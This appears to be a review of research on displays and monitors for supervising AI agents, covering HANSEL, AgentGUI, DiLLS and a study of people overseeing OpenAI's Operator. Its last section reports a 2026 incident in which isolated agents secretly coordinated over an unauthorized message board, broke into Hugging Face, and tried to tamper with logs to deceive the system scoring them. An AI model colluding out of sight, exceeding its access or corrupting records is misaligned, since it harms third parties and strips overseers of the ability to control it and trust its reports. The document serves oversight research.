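Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL to shorten the search through a trace. It uses a language model to select the web pages that an agent relied on for its answer, then shows them as working pages with the agent's filters and search terms still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people with varied backgrounds checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with a limit of five minutes per answer. The comparison version showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Participants could see the full trace with both versions.

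Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built AgentGUI, a dashboard for people who run several agents for hours at a time. It visually separates reasoning, tool use and results, and includes a timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity. Eight people answered questions about two recorded traces, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other.

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on failures in multi-agent systems. It arranges the record in three layers: the overall plans, the actions within each plan, and the detailed log of each operation. Twelve developers of multi-agent systems had 20 minutes to diagnose one failed task with DiLLS and 20 minutes to diagnose a different one with a chronological log.

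| | Comparison display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| HANSEL: time for a correct answer (s) | 168 | 130 |
| HANSEL: correct answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| AgentGUI: time per question (s) | 145 | 90 |
| AgentGUI: correct answers | 80% | 93% |
| DiLLS: failures reported in 20 minutes | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| DiLLS: confidence (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant except HANSEL's gain in accuracy (p = 0.29). When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. HANSEL saved time, but participants using it still failed to correct about a third of the agent's errors.

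HANSEL seems to be faster because it spares people from repeating the agent's search. Participants reached 23 of 46 correct answers without leaving HANSEL, compared with 2 of 42 without leaving the comparison display. In one task, the agent had looked for an apartment in Highland Park when the user wanted one in Detroit. With HANSEL, a person could see the wrong location and change it on the same page.

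But HANSEL starts from pages the agent visited, so it can't point to a better source the agent never opened. The model that selects the pages also missed 14% of those the researchers had marked as evidence. Of the 532 details it extracted, 86 were either not visible on the page or irrelevant to the answer.

The AgentGUI result shows how well participants could find facts. They answered questions such as how an agent had spent its time and what files it had produced, and the questions indicated where to look. Finding facts this way is useful to a developer who has just returned to six agents, but the result doesn't show that the developer would notice a mistake such as a wrong assumption. The gain in accuracy is also partly due to one participant who scored 50% with the existing dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%.

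The DiLLS study gave participants a fixed amount of time, so its measure of speed is the number of failures they reported. It has no similar measure of accuracy. Sheng and colleagues counted and classified the reports but did not check them against a known list of failures, so some of the extra reports may have been wrong.

Sheng and colleagues offer one indirect sign of accuracy, which is agreement between participants. Three people examined each case with each display. All three reported 58% of the failures found with DiLLS, compared with 20% of those found in the log. But DiLLS also highlights plans and actions that it classifies as failed, so people may have agreed because they followed the same highlights. This could also explain their higher confidence with DiLLS.

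DiLLS was most clearly useful for finding problems that involve the whole plan, such as a skipped action. One participant noticed that a group of agents had revised its plan, found the same article again and still failed to extract the information it needed, but had recorded this as progress. The participant discovered the contradiction by comparing the two plans, which would have been far apart in the log.

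DiLLS is closer to the developer's problem than the single-agent displays are, but its agents are all directed by one coordinating agent. B and C have no coordinator, so their conflict would not appear as a failed step in a shared plan. ParallelPilot handles independent coding agents, but its evaluation didn't test whether people could find errors in the agents' work.

### Letting a model read the trace

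A language model can also check the trace for the operator. AgentGUI includes an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and the files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing.

Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on a task in which small models had to produce 15 files from a patient's records. After one audit, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. But they scored only whether the files existed, not whether they were correct, and a missing file is among the easiest errors to detect.

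People may still have to find the harder errors themselves for some time. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models located only a small fraction of the errors in agents' traces. Newer models may do better, but an automated reader gives the operator another summary and the operator has to decide whether to trust it.

### Seeing only where the agent went

Even an accurate trace can narrow what the operator notices, because it follows the agent's path. Tang and colleagues studied this with 22 people, who each did eight web tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent Operator doing eight others. Each task involved one of 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a misleading question or a false impression of scarcity. Participants did not know the study was about these designs.

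During the recordings, the screen showed the agent's written plan next to its actions. Participants could pause the video, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping the task.

Several participants said they looked only at the product the agent had chosen and overlooked manipulation on the rest of the page. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." When asked, participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. This difference is small, so the interviews are the stronger evidence.

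The display took up some of the participants' attention. Eight described switching between the plan and the actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues argue that this left participants less able to evaluate the page.

Participants nevertheless tended to avoid more manipulation when they supervised the agent. For example, the proportion who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80%. The paper states that avoidance improved in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two.

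People can avoid a trap without noticing it. Participants often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Part of the improvement may also be due to the agent. Operator was the most resistant of the six agents tested, so some of the manipulation would probably have failed without supervision.

The same narrowing could affect a developer who reads B's trace from beginning to end. The developer would see the shared function as B saw it, with a good reason for every edit, and might never look at the checkout page that C is trying to protect. Looking at the state of the whole project before opening any trace might reduce this effect, but Tang and colleagues didn't test that approach.

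### Messages outside the display

Agents can interact in ways their supervisors do not expect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in an internal test of hacking skills communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated on a "message board" that nobody had authorized. UNDEF's summary of the investigation, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

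If OpenAI had used a display that drew a line between any two agents connected by an approved channel, the display would have shown no lines between any of the 719,400 possible pairs of its 1,200 agents. That would have been accurate about the approved channels, but it would have missed that the agents were communicating. An ASP dashboard would not have shown the messages either, because the protocol excludes their content. Unless some component had reported the agents' behaviour, they could all have appeared busy and healthy.

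The messages were recorded, since the investigators could study them afterwards. But a complete feed would have been of little use to a person, because reading 70,000 items at 10 seconds each would take about 194 hours. A single alert would have been enough. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages, so even one is worth investigating, and false alarms should be rare.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an account of the company's technical report, states that a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. OpenAI missed this and other signs or failed to act on them. Part of the problem was communication, since some staff reportedly also knew about the message board but apparently did not tell the executives responsible for security.

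OpenAI realized only after the attack on Hugging Face that its own agents were behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the sequence of events, based on a talk by OpenAI. After an internal investigation, OpenAI staff asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked. They discovered the agents' role when they learned that the credentials had already been revoked.

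Independent evidence of what staff noticed is limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The alert on 27 June came before that period, so the account of it rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's safeguards for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It also describes plans to monitor the models' chains of thought, the reasoning text they produce as they work. This monitoring could reveal agents that openly write down what they intend to do, but an agent's stated reasons may not match its actions.

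Ordinary logs are also limited because agents may try to tamper with them. Greenblatt (2026), in a post about the same investigation, reports that the agents tried this as part of an effort to deceive the system that scored their work. An operator therefore needs at least one record that the agents cannot change.

For the developer with six coding agents, the unrecorded channel is likely to be more ordinary, such as a code comment or shared file where one agent could leave an instruction for another. A panel of messages between agents wouldn't show the instruction, but a history of file changes would, if it were stored where the agents couldn't edit it. The developer would still need an alert for unexpected changes to shared files, or to review the history regularly.
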